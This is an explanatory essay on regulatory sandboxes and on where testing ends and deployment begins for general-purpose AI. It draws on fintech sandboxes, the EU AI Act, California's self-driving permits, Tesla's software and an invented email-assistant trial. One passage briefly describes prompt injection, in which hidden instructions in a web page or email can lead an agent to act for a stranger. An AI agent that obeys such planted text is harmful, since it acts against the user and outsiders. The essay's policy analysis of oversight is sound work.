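# Containment in regulatory sandboxes for general-purpose AI with real users

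## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it can contain

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a time-limited trial of a new product. Typically, a firm offers the product to a small number of real customers, officials monitor the trial, and some rules are suspended until it ends. Financial regulators spread the idea in the second half of the 2010s, mainly for payment apps and other financial technology ("fintech"). Governments have since set up sandboxes for energy, health care, transport, data protection and artificial intelligence (AI).

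Containment is the set of limits on such a trial, meant to keep possible harm bounded, visible to the people in charge, and stoppable. These limits are fairly easy to define for a payment app, because a regulator can cap the number of customers, the money each may hold, and how long the trial runs. An AI system that will attempt almost anything a user types is harder to limit, especially if it can open web pages and send messages on the user's behalf.

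### Three features, often with one missing

Three features recur in descriptions of sandboxes. The regulator relaxes some rules for the participant, the test takes place in conditions close to the real world, and the regulator gives guidance on how the law applies to the product.

In *MAS Proposes a "Regulatory Sandbox" for FinTech Experiments* (2016), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed that fintech firms provide actual services to customers while it relaxed specific requirements. Its officials would stay in contact with each firm from application to exit.

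The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, advises sandbox participants but does not relax any rules for them, because EU data-protection law gives it no power to grant exemptions. For that reason it uses the term "sandbox" and avoids "regulatory sandbox". One participant in 2024 was France Travail, the public employment agency, with a tool for jobseekers built on a large language model. The CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users away from typing in personal data, and filters for sensitive terms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

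Some schemes also lack live testing and consist mainly of dialogue between the firm and the regulator. The regulator's involvement is more essential. European Commission staff have written that a sandbox can operate without derogations (permissions to depart from a rule) but needs a competent authority to take part.

So we can tell very little about a scheme's need for containment from the label "regulatory sandbox" alone. A scheme that only gives advice need not expose anyone to the AI system, and if it doesn't, it needs no containment. Containment becomes a problem once there is a live test, and a bigger one if the regulator has also lifted protections that customers and others would normally have.

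### From mobile money to the AI Act

Regulatory sandboxes existed before the term did. In 2004 the Philippine telecom company Globe took a plan to issue electronic money to the central bank. The country had no rules for electronic money, but the central bank let Globe go ahead under close supervision. In *Why “Regulatory Sandboxes” May Hold the Key to Responsible Digital Financial Inclusion*, published in Innovations, the digital finance adviser John Owens calls this the original regulatory sandbox.

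GSMA's *The Philippines* (2025), a report from the mobile operators' trade body, describes how this "test and learn" approach worked. Officials talked with the providers continuously, identified risks as they appeared, and asked for changes. Formal e-money rules came only in 2009 and limited customers to loading 100,000 pesos a month. The central bank did not formalize this approach until 2022, when it created a sandbox with stages for application, evaluation, testing and exit.

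According to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the term "regulatory sandbox" with a scheme that most accounts date to 2016 and some to 2015. By 2020 the World Bank's researchers had counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, with trials lasting from two weeks to two years. In transport, some governments changed traffic rules so that developers could run self-driving cars on public roads, often under names such as "testbed" or "pilot". AI sandboxes came later, and the Datasphere Initiative counted 31 national sandboxes with an AI focus in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

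The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives its own definition in Article 3(55). A competent authority creates a controlled setting, and for a limited time providers can use it to build, train and try out an innovative AI system. The provider and the authority agree on a plan for the work, and the authority supervises it. Testing in real-world conditions is allowed "where appropriate" but not required. The definition doesn't mention relaxed rules, but another article protects participants from administrative fines if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. As adopted, the Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026.

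Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, describe two versions of sandbox participation. In the core version, a provider gets legal and procedural guidance. The extended version adds structured technical testing in areas such as accuracy, bias and cybersecurity. The distinction has no legal force, but it shows how two firms could both truthfully report having been through the EU's scheme when only one had its system tested there.

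### Isolation and bounded exposure

The word "sandbox" came from the software industry, where programmers used it for a separate environment in which they could run suspicious code or launch a mock attack without harming the host computer or its network. Containment in that setting means complete isolation, so it fails if anything gets out.

Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" and changed its meaning. The Monetary Authority of Singapore wrote in its 2016 proposal that failure is often a feature of such experiments, and that the scheme's purpose was to "contain the consequences of failure" for customers, not to prevent failure altogether. Its *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines*, published that November, explain that because the firm is serving actual customers, the trial must have a well-defined space and duration, and the consequences of failure must stay within those limits.

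On the application form, a firm had to propose start and end dates, a type of customer, a maximum number of customers, and other measurable limits such as caps on transactions or cash holdings, and justify its choices. It also had to estimate the largest loss the trial could cause, including knock-on effects. Brunei Darussalam Central Bank's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines*, as amended in May 2026, still contain the phrase about the consequences of failure.

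Containment of this kind is bounded exposure. Real people are affected, within limits that someone set beforehand.

A trial with real users can limit exposure to harm but cannot eliminate it. Once a user has read an answer, it has left the test environment, and the user may act on it, repeat it to a colleague or lose money because of it. The organisers could rule out all such harm only by keeping people from using the product, but the trial needs that use to produce evidence.

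Philosophers who study technology as a form of experiment have come to a similar view. The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject summarizes Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning in systems made partly of people. Another contributor, Schiaffonati, distinguishes control in advance, which relies on anticipating what will happen, from control after an artefact has entered society, which does not rely on anticipating everything.

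A careful designer can isolate the dangerous parts of a system and leave the rest live. For example, an assistant might send its emails to dummy addresses and browse copies of websites while a real person types the requests. This reduces exposure, and sensible trials start this way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore expected firms to test in a laboratory before applying, and to use live scenarios only for uncertainties that a test environment could not reasonably simulate.

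Tests on stand-ins mostly provide evidence about how a system behaves with stand-ins, not with real users and accounts. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) considers agents that score well on self-hosted copies of web applications. It finds that the scores support the claim that the agents can complete tasks with those particular tools, but grades the evidence of containment as absent for the further claim that they are safe on real accounts. Someone must eventually run a live trial, or the product will be released without one.

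### What a trial's boundary consists of

Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu's European research arm, use "AI sandbox" much more widely than lawyers do. For them it covers any controlled and instrumented test environment, from a simulator to a supervised field trial. Their model of such an environment is still a good tool for taking a live trial apart. They write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

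and illustrate it with a warehouse robot on a test stand.

- **U**, the system under test, is the robot's controller.
- **E**, the environment, is a model of the warehouse together with a real gripper and load.
- **B**, the boundary, consists of a separate network segment and a guarded work cell.
- **C** covers the inputs that the testers vary, such as where objects lie and how long commands are delayed.
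- **M**, monitoring, records forces and the timing of commands.
- **I**, intervention, is a safety relay that trips when contact exceeds the permitted range.
- **A**, the record, keeps those traces together with the controller version and the gripper's calibration.
- **R**, residual risk, is whatever the rest leaves uncovered: contact with a human being, which the test never represented, and combinations of delays that nobody tried.

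The two kinds of containment differ in how they treat residual risk, R. Someone who builds an isolated test environment tries to reduce R towards zero, while someone who runs a live trial accepts that some risk will remain and should be able to say what it consists of.

In the model, harm can escape through the boundary, but an attack or an error can also corrupt the apparatus, so that the record shows a safer system than the one that ran. This failure is easy to overlook, and it can mislead the regulator even when the trial's limits contain the harm.

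Official supervision in a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans, reports and written guidance. Singh and colleagues treat these as evidence about procedure and warn against mistaking participation for technical validation or certification. They also have a rule for how far one weak piece of evidence should limit the final claim, which matters most when a trial ends. Their model includes residual risk but doesn't settle how much of it the public should have to bear.

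### When a trial on the public is acceptable

That is an ethical question, and the most developed answer is in van de Poel (2015), *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel argues that better prediction can only partly solve this problem, because some effects show up only in use. Introducing a new technology is therefore a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one, and the remaining choice is whether to run it responsibly.

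Van de Poel finds informed consent an insufficient safeguard. The organisers often cannot identify everyone the technology will affect. Even if they could, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information a rational person would want before consenting may also not exist yet.

He instead used four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He sorted the articles of three codes for experiments on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) under these principles, then adapted the resulting requirements to technology, which produced sixteen conditions.

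- *Avoiding harm.* There are no other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors data and risks while respecting privacy. The organisers are able and willing to adapt or stop. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not become locked in, and avoid experiments that undermine resilience.
- *Doing good.* It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and responsibilities are clearly distributed.
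- *Autonomy.* The subjects are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body approves it.
- *Justice.* Vulnerable subjects stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Van de Poel's condition on containing risks, an ethical version of bounded exposure, is deliberately weaker than the medical rule it comes from. The Nuremberg Code prohibits experiments where death or disabling injury is to be expected. Van de Poel does not make this an absolute prohibition for new technologies, because completely avoiding harm, or even particular harms, is usually impossible with them.

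Scaling up gradually limits the size of any one mistake and gives the organisers a chance to learn before the next step. The condition on stopping requires both the ability and the willingness to stop, and a firm with investors may find the willingness difficult. Resilience is on the list because containment works against risks that somebody expected, and people need some capacity to cope with the others.

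Van de Poel describes the conditions as duties that hold unless stronger moral reasons override them, and explicitly not as a checklist. He adds that experience may show that some need rewriting. That position is reasonable for a philosopher but awkward for an official deciding an application, because "as far as reasonably possible" sets no numerical threshold.

In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and colleagues (2025) concede that the conditions lack practical guidance and do not distinguish between kinds of AI. They propose testing classroom AI gradually, first by exploring its likely effects with the people concerned, then through small prototype tests in controlled settings, and finally in field experiments. They recommend these steps at the lower levels of a six-level scale of automation and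 would make them mandatory from the fourth level, where the teacher begins to hand oversight to the software. The idea applies readily to other fields, since software that acts with less supervision gives people fewer chances to catch its mistakes.

Together, the sixteen conditions and the boundary model suggest seven parts of a fence around a live trial. The match is loose in places.

| Part of the fence | Related conditions (van de Poel) | Related components (Singh and colleagues) |
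|---|---|---|
| Legal line between test and ordinary use | Other means of learning exhausted | Boundary |
| Number of people exposed | Deliberate scaling up | Environment |
| Permitted tasks | Risks contained as far as reasonably possible | Boundary, varied inputs |
| People outside the trial | Fair spread of hazards and benefits | Environment, residual risk |
| Exemptions from the law | Approval by a legitimate body; protection of the vulnerable | No direct counterpart |
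| Watching and stopping | Monitoring; ability and willingness to stop; clear responsibilities | Monitoring, intervention |
| Exit | No lock-in; reversal of harm or compensation | Record, residual risk |

Regulators have experience with most of these. Limits on customers are routine in finance, and engineers of self-driving cars call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds and weather a system is built for. General-purpose AI makes several parts of a sandbox harder to apply.

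### General-purpose AI, agents and an invented assistant

General-purpose AI is an AI model, or a system built on one, that can do many different tasks, including some its developer never planned for. Familiar examples are chatbots built on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and then train further to follow instructions. Abilities such as drafting a lease or explaining a blood test come from this training rather than from separate programs, and the user's request determines the task. A regulator therefore cannot learn the product's functions from a specification, as one could for a payment app. The output may also differ when the same person asks the same question twice, so one satisfactory answer is only moderate evidence that later answers will be satisfactory.

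An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a calendar. It writes a request to use a tool, an ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or something stops it. An agent's mistakes can reach other people's inboxes and accounts before the user has checked them. A stranger can also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the model may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. In July 2025, Singapore announced the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which covers agents and this risk in particular.

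In this invented example, a company has built a general-purpose assistant that can browse the web and send email from the user's own account. The company has tested it in an isolated environment, with copied websites and dummy mailboxes, and now wants to see how it behaves with real ones. A regulator agrees to supervise a trial with 2,000 adult volunteers over 26 weeks, or 52,000 user-weeks if nobody drops out.

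In the boundary model, the system under test is the language model plus the software that connects it to its tools. The environment consists of the volunteers, their mailboxes, the open web, and everyone who receives a message. The boundary so far consists of two numbers, 2,000 and 26, and neither limits what the assistant may do at any given time or whom it may write to. A dentist's receptionist who gets a request to move an appointment has never heard of the trial. The company can log each message and suspend all 2,000 accounts at once, but it cannot call back an email that someone has already read, so that counts as a residual risk from the first day.

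## Where testing ends and deployment begins

The hypothetical trial of an email assistant legally counts as a trial only if the company has not yet released the product. Most of a maker's legal duties begin at release, so what the law counts as release determines which protections the volunteers and the people they correspond with have during the trial.

Financial regulators usually decide where testing ends and deployment begins for one firm at a time. A company normally needs a licence before it can hold customers' money, but the terms of its admission to a sandbox set when and to what extent it may start without a full licence. Regulators of self-driving cars and the EU's AI legislators have instead written general definitions, which every firm can read in advance but some can design around.

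### California's three permits

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver at the wheel, then test without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each step up requires a set number of test miles, which is 50,000 for ordinary cars.

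| Permit | Who watches the car | Members of the public on board | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the driver's seat, whom the manufacturer has certified as competent | Allowed as passengers | Barred |
| Testing without a driver | Nobody has to sit in the driver's seat | Allowed as passengers | Barred |
| Deployment | Depends on the design; some vehicles need a person ready to take over | Customers, including owners and lessees | Allowed, subject to other licences |

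California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing as operation on public roads "by employees, contractors, or designees of a manufacturer" to assess, demonstrate and validate the system. Its companion rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, define deployment as operation "by members of the public" without such ties to a manufacturer, or operation for sale, lease or paid transport, "or otherwise making commercially available outside of a testing program".

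Under the rules, letting the public operate a self-driving car or using it commercially counts as deployment. Someone who summons a driverless test car and enters a destination does not count as operating it, because a passenger neither engages the technology nor monitors it. A manufacturer can therefore carry the public in cars with nobody at the wheel and still be testing, as long as the rides are free. Charging any fare would make the same service a deployment, even though the ride would be no more dangerous.

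Whether a company charges for rides is a decent indicator of its motive, though a poor one of how dangerous the rides are. A company that earns nothing from a ride has less reason to offer more rides than its engineers need. An inspector can also check whether passengers paid without judging anyone's intentions.

In California, a manufacturer can renew its permit to test autonomous vehicles every two years, so testing has no time limit. CBT News reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, logged more than 13 million autonomous testing miles between 2014 and 2023 and needed seven regulatory approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

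The DMV regulates testing too. Before a manufacturer takes a vehicle onto a public road, it must have tested it under controlled conditions that resemble the intended ones as closely as practicable. It must also show that it could pay five million dollars in damages and identify every test vehicle and its software version. These duties apply even if only employees ride in the cars, because other people use the same roads.

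The dispute over heavy trucks shows that testing alone can raise safety concerns, since a truck on a test permit is as heavy as a deployed one. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the April rules lifted a ban on testing autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds, and that Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits in August. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel. Days before the permits were issued, the trade union Teamsters California asked a court to repeal the rules, arguing in part that the DMV had not properly weighed the risk to other road users.

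### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The EU's AI Act ties most of its duties to two events. The wording below follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes legislators made in July 2026.

*Placing on the market* happens when a business first makes an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available in the EU for others to distribute or use. *Putting into service* is the supply of a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use", for its intended purpose. Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act has no equivalent of California's distinction between free and paid rides, because supply counts whether or not it is free.

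Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57, which governs sandboxes, or of Article 60.

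Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox, but only tests of high-risk systems, which are mainly those for sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The July 2026 amendments extended the article to AI covered by certain EU product laws. A provider needs an approved plan, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.

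Combining the two articles gives four cases, and the Act provides for three of them.

| System | Tested inside a sandbox | Tested outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Article 57, with safeguards agreed under Article 58(4); Article 76(2), as adopted in 2024, adds the Article 60 conditions | Article 60 |
| Not high-risk, such as an ordinary chatbot | Article 57, with safeguards agreed under Article 58(4) | No provision |

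It is unclear how the law treats a chatbot that a company tries out on the public without joining a sandbox. On a strict reading, the chatbot is not protected, because Article 57 covers only sandboxes and Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, which this chatbot is not. If the company supplies the chatbot commercially, even for free, it has placed it on the market.

A more lenient reading relies on the purpose of the law. Legislators gave the riskiest systems a supervised route to field trials, and it would be odd if they had left mostly harmless systems without one. On this reading, a small chatbot trial would be ordinary development work, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

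The lenient reading conflicts with the same article, which does not extend the exclusion to testing in real-world conditions. A company might reply that its trial keeps the exclusion because it does not meet the conditions of Article 57 or 60 and so falls outside the definition of such testing. But then a firm that ignored the conditions would be less regulated than one that met them, which can hardly be what anyone intended. The strict reading fits the text better, though it produces a stranger policy.

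A provider that places an ordinary chatbot on the market must mainly make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. But if the provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, the trial may be the first supply of that model, which would trigger a separate set of duties for model developers.

The phrase "for its intended purpose" is also hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Under the Act, the provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A hiring tool has an obvious purpose, but a general-purpose AI system, by the Act's own definition, can serve many. If the provider writes "general assistance", almost any use counts as testing the system for its intended purpose. If it writes "managing personal appointments and correspondence", the trial has a clearer limit, but a volunteer who asks the assistant to rank job applicants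 goes beyond it, and the Act's high-risk rules may apply. Either way, the provider's own wording can determine which row of the table applies.

California issues a permit for each stage, but in the EU a provider often moves from testing to deployment without an official's involvement. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity and then start selling, so an authority may learn that a test has ended only after the product is in use.

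### A free research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as a "research preview". It was free, and the company asked users for feedback, which was a real research purpose. The name also gave some warning that the product was unfinished. But people could sign up without an invitation, and more than a million did so within five days. The preview had no end date and no plan agreed with a regulator.

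The definitions above did not apply to ChatGPT when it launched, but under both California's and the EU's, the launch would have been a deployment from the first day. California distinguishes company personnel from members of the public, and users operated ChatGPT themselves. Under the EU's definition, OpenAI supplied a product for use, and it does not matter that nobody paid. Calling the launch a "research preview" would not have changed either result. California's definition of testing does include a research purpose, but it also requires the company's own people to operate the system.

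Payment alone is a poor criterion for deciding when testing ends. On that basis, ChatGPT would have remained a test until OpenAI introduced a paid subscription in February 2023. By then it already had a mass audience, including students and office workers who used it for their ordinary work, and this widespread use was most of what made the launch important.

### Software that the driver must supervise

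Tesla's driving software is a harder case because the company sells it to the public, while California law does not treat the cars as autonomous.

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes the usual classification of driving automation. At Level 2, software steers, accelerates and brakes, and a human driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. California's testing and deployment permits cover Levels 3 to 5. Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires a supervising driver, so the company can sell it without either permit.

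Tesla reported no autonomous test miles to California after 2019 and only 562 miles since 2016, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. The state's test reports omit any automation below Level 3, according to the California DMV. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, reported about 2.88 million Teslas with "FSD (Supervised)" or "FSD (Beta)" when it opened an investigation into offences such as running red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). "Beta" is the software industry's word for a version still in testing, so customers using FSD (Beta) were driving a self-described test version on public roads, outside the state's testing system.

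A test car with a safety driver and a Tesla under supervision both have software that does the driving and a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. In the test car, that person works for the manufacturer or on its behalf, has been trained, and is listed with the DMV, while in the Tesla the person is a customer. The legal difference depends on what the software can do on its own, and under the testing rules a vehicle can be an autonomous test vehicle even if a human is monitoring it. This gives a manufacturer a reason to keep describing its software as assistance as it gets steadily closer to driving alone.

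The DMV's new definition of an autonomous vehicle may narrow the gap. It includes vehicles "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3 or above. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department may use the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's own classification. Read broadly, "designed with the goal" could cover supervised software whose maker openly aims at full autonomy. That would be drastic, because cars that people already own would become unpermitted autonomous vehicles. In February 2026, before the new wording took effect, the department's position was that Tesla's vehicles could not at that time "operate as autonomous vehicles", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot'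 marketing terms*.

Regulators have instead acted on Tesla's marketing and on the software's faults. In December 2025 California found that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its cars with the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the second name to make clear that a driver must supervise, and it avoided suspension of its licences by also dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The American name is still Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

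A product's name affects how closely drivers watch the road. Calling a product a test does not make it one, and a misleading name can make the product more dangerous by encouraging people to trust it too much.

Since October 2024, federal investigators have been studying how Tesla's FSD software copes with reduced visibility. By the time they upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, NHTSA had counted nine crashes or fires, one of them fatal. The upgraded inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency must complete this kind of analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. A permit system requires evidence before the public is exposed, whereas defect law depends on reports of failures, which for supervised software come from customers' journeys.

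Tesla has also moved into services that look more like deployment. In July 2025 it began what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the cars had human drivers using FSD. CBT News notes that both state regulators and Tesla, in its own disclosures, treat FSD as not fully autonomous. In October 2026 Tesla Robotaxi LLC was one of 26 companies with a permit to test with a driver, according to California DMV (2026).

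In Austin, Texas, where the requirements are lighter, Tesla began commercial deployment of the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. Tesla had itself certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the day deployment began (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Whether Tesla was testing or deploying therefore depended as much on the state as on the technology.

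### A model that only its developer uses

An AI company may let its own staff use a trained model for months to write software, run experiments and operate internal tools before releasing it to customers, or may decide never to release it. The public has no access and nobody pays, so this use is still development under the criteria by which ChatGPT counted as deployed.

Under the AI Act, putting an AI *system* into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a company can bring a system under the Act without having any customers. For general-purpose AI *models*, however, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, and the definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a plain reading, a developer could use a very capable model intensively in-house and never trigger the duties that apply to general-purpose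 models.

The software the company builds around the model might still be a system put into service for the company's own use. But the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, and writing code is not listed as one. The Act also excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that also uses its model for commercial engineering would have trouble meeting that condition.

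California's car rules treat employees in the opposite way. Manufacturers normally test cars with their own staff, and they need a permit as soon as they test on a public road. Applied to AI, this would separate a model in an isolated test environment, comparable to a car on a private track, from an agent that staff have connected to the open internet and real email accounts. The agent would need a permit, like a car on a public road, even if only employees gave it instructions.

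The analogy has limits. A road is a definite place, while a connection to the outside comes in degrees, from reading a public web page to sending a stranger a message. Some in-house risks don't require a connection, such as a flaw in code that the model wrote and the company later shipped to customers. A serious objection to licensing internal use in general is that developers need to try a model out to find its flaws, and requiring a permit for every internal experiment would slow the safety testing that regulators want done before release. A rule limited to actions that affect outsiders would avoid much of this delay, though it would not cover the flawed code.

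### Which criterion does the work

Each criterion that someone might use to separate testing from deployment gives a different pattern of answers for these cases.

| Criterion | ChatGPT at launch | Tesla's supervised software | Model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's label | Test | Test while named "Beta" | Development |
| Payment | Test | Deployment | Development |
| Openness to the public | Deployment | Deployment | Development |
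| Reliance by users | Unclear at first, deployment within months | Deployment | Deployment, if staff depend on it |
| Effects that are hard to reverse | Depends on what users do with the answers | Deployment, since crashes are permanent | Depends on the model's tools |

Existing definitions rightly rely mainly on whether a product is open to the public. This criterion gives the sensible answer for both products that ordinary people could get, and officials can check it from outside. In California, the payment criterion also covers a company that keeps control of the vehicle but sells the ride. If payment were the only criterion, a free product could reach any number of people and still count as a test.

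Reliance comes closer to the reason for separating testing from deployment. Testers expect failures and check for them, while people who rely on a product have stopped checking. But reliance grows gradually and differs from user to user, so it would be hard to write into a permit. It is more useful as something to measure during a trial and as a reason to penalize product names that encourage too much trust.

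Article 60 makes reversibility a condition of lawful testing, not the dividing line between testing and release. That seems right, because a test can have irreversible effects and still be a test, as when a car crashes on a test drive. The condition suits a hiring tool, whose recommendation a person can ignore, better than an agent that sends email.

None of this deals well with the in-house model. To cover it, the law would need to consider whether the system acts on people outside the trial, which the definitions of market supply leave out. California's testing rules come closest because they apply to anyone who drives an autonomous car among other road users, whatever the stage of development.

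### One threshold or several

With a single clear threshold, a company can find out before it acts whether a duty applies, and a court can later establish the day the duty began. The threshold is also harder to dispute. Without one, a company can keep a product in "beta" or "preview" for years, making each expansion only slightly larger than the last, and a regulator has no particular step to identify as the start of deployment.

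Risk grows with the number of users, the system's freedom to act and the trust people place in it, rather than jumping on the day of release. A single threshold tends to leave too little regulation before it and a great deal immediately after it, which rewards firms for stopping just short of it. Tesla's position at Level 2 of driving automation is a clear example. The alternative is to release in stages, widening access from staff to invited testers, then to a limited group of the public, and finally to anyone, with obligations that increase at each stage. This would make van de Poel's condition of deliberate scaling up a legal requirement.

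California uses several bright lines, with a permit at each, so obligations grow in stages but a company always knows which stage it is in. A gradient with vague steps would lose that clarity, which makes a bright line useful. California's design seems to me the better one, and the rules that came in this April improve it by making the DMV rely less on the manufacturer's own description.

 It still depends on products entering at the bottom step, and a company that classifies its software as driver assistance does not have to.

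If the invented trial took place in the EU, joining the sandbox would be the only clear way for it to count as a test, because the assistant's stated purpose, managing personal appointments and correspondence, is not on the high-risk list. The company and the regulator therefore agree on a plan that defines where testing ends in terms both can check. Only the 2,000 enrolled people may connect an account, and access ends for all of them after 26 weeks. The company's employees may use the assistant on real mailboxes only if they enrol and count towards the 2,000, because their emails reach outsiders just as the other volunteers' do. If the company opens access to anyone else, or leaves accounts running after the last day, it has released the product, whether or not it charges and whatever it calls the new phase.

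## How many people are exposed, and what a small trial can show

An exposure cap limits how many people or vehicles, or how much money, a trial may involve. In the invented trial, the cap is 2,000 volunteers. A low cap limits the damage if the assistant is harmful, but it also limits what the company can learn, since a harm that affects one user in 50,000 will probably not appear among 2,000. This limit on learning matters a great deal for general-purpose AI, because a company may go from a small trial to many millions of users in one step.

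### What the caps count

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets a separate cap for each test. According to its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the size of a test is strictly limited, but the group of customers should still be big enough to produce statistically relevant data. Most people at an FCA event on the subject thought three to six months was long enough for a test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), most start-ups received a restricted authorisation, which let them test only up to the volumes in their own testing plans. The FCA's current web page, *Regulatory Sandbox*, still gives no number and mentions only a small scale and a limited number of consumers.

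Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope*, a firm in the state's fintech sandbox has 24 months to test with up to 10,000 consumers. The attorney general can raise this to 17,500 if the firm shows adequate capital, risk management and oversight. The statute also limits each customer of a money-transfer service to $2,500 per transfer and $25,000 in total, or $15,000 and $50,000 with the attorney general's agreement. A lender can issue consumer loans of up to $15,000 each and $50,000 per person.

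Because Arizona caps both the number of people in a trial and the money involved, an official can calculate in advance the most money a trial could handle. For a money-transfer firm, that maximum is $250 million under the standard limits and $875 million under the raised limits, though few start-ups would come near either figure. A trial of an email assistant has no comparable maximum.

In the UK's Digital Securities Sandbox, which the Bank of England runs with the FCA, firms use new technology to record who owns bonds and similar assets and to settle trades in them. The sandbox caps the value of the securities involved. Under the Bank of England's *Guidance on the operation of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2024), a firm starts live business with a limit of £600 million in UK government bonds and can ask for up to £1.25 billion. For sterling corporate bonds, the range is £900 million to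 £1.5 billion. The caps apply to the amount outstanding at any one time, so a firm can reuse capacity when a bond matures. Separate limits cover the sandbox as a whole.

The Bank treats these limits as its main protection against risks to financial stability, but it names one risk that they may not reduce. An attacker who gets into a participant's systems could spread the attack to other institutions, for example through phishing emails. The Bank notes that this risk depends on how good everyone's security is, not on how much business the firm does. The invented assistant has the same problem. If an attacker takes over one volunteer's account and writes to the volunteer's bank, the risk to that bank is the same whether the trial has 200 participants or 2,000.

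The US federal government caps some exemptions from car safety standards by number of vehicles. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation can grant temporary exemptions on any of four grounds. For three of them, an exemption can cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period, and it lasts up to two years before the maker must reapply. The fourth ground, economic hardship, has no such cap, but only companies that made 10,000 vehicles or fewer in their latest year of production can use it.

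The 2,500 limit still applied in July 2026, when the government allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to put up to that many vehicles a year into commercial service (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The formal grant (NHTSA, 2026) runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, and the agency will authorise operations in steps as the technology matures.

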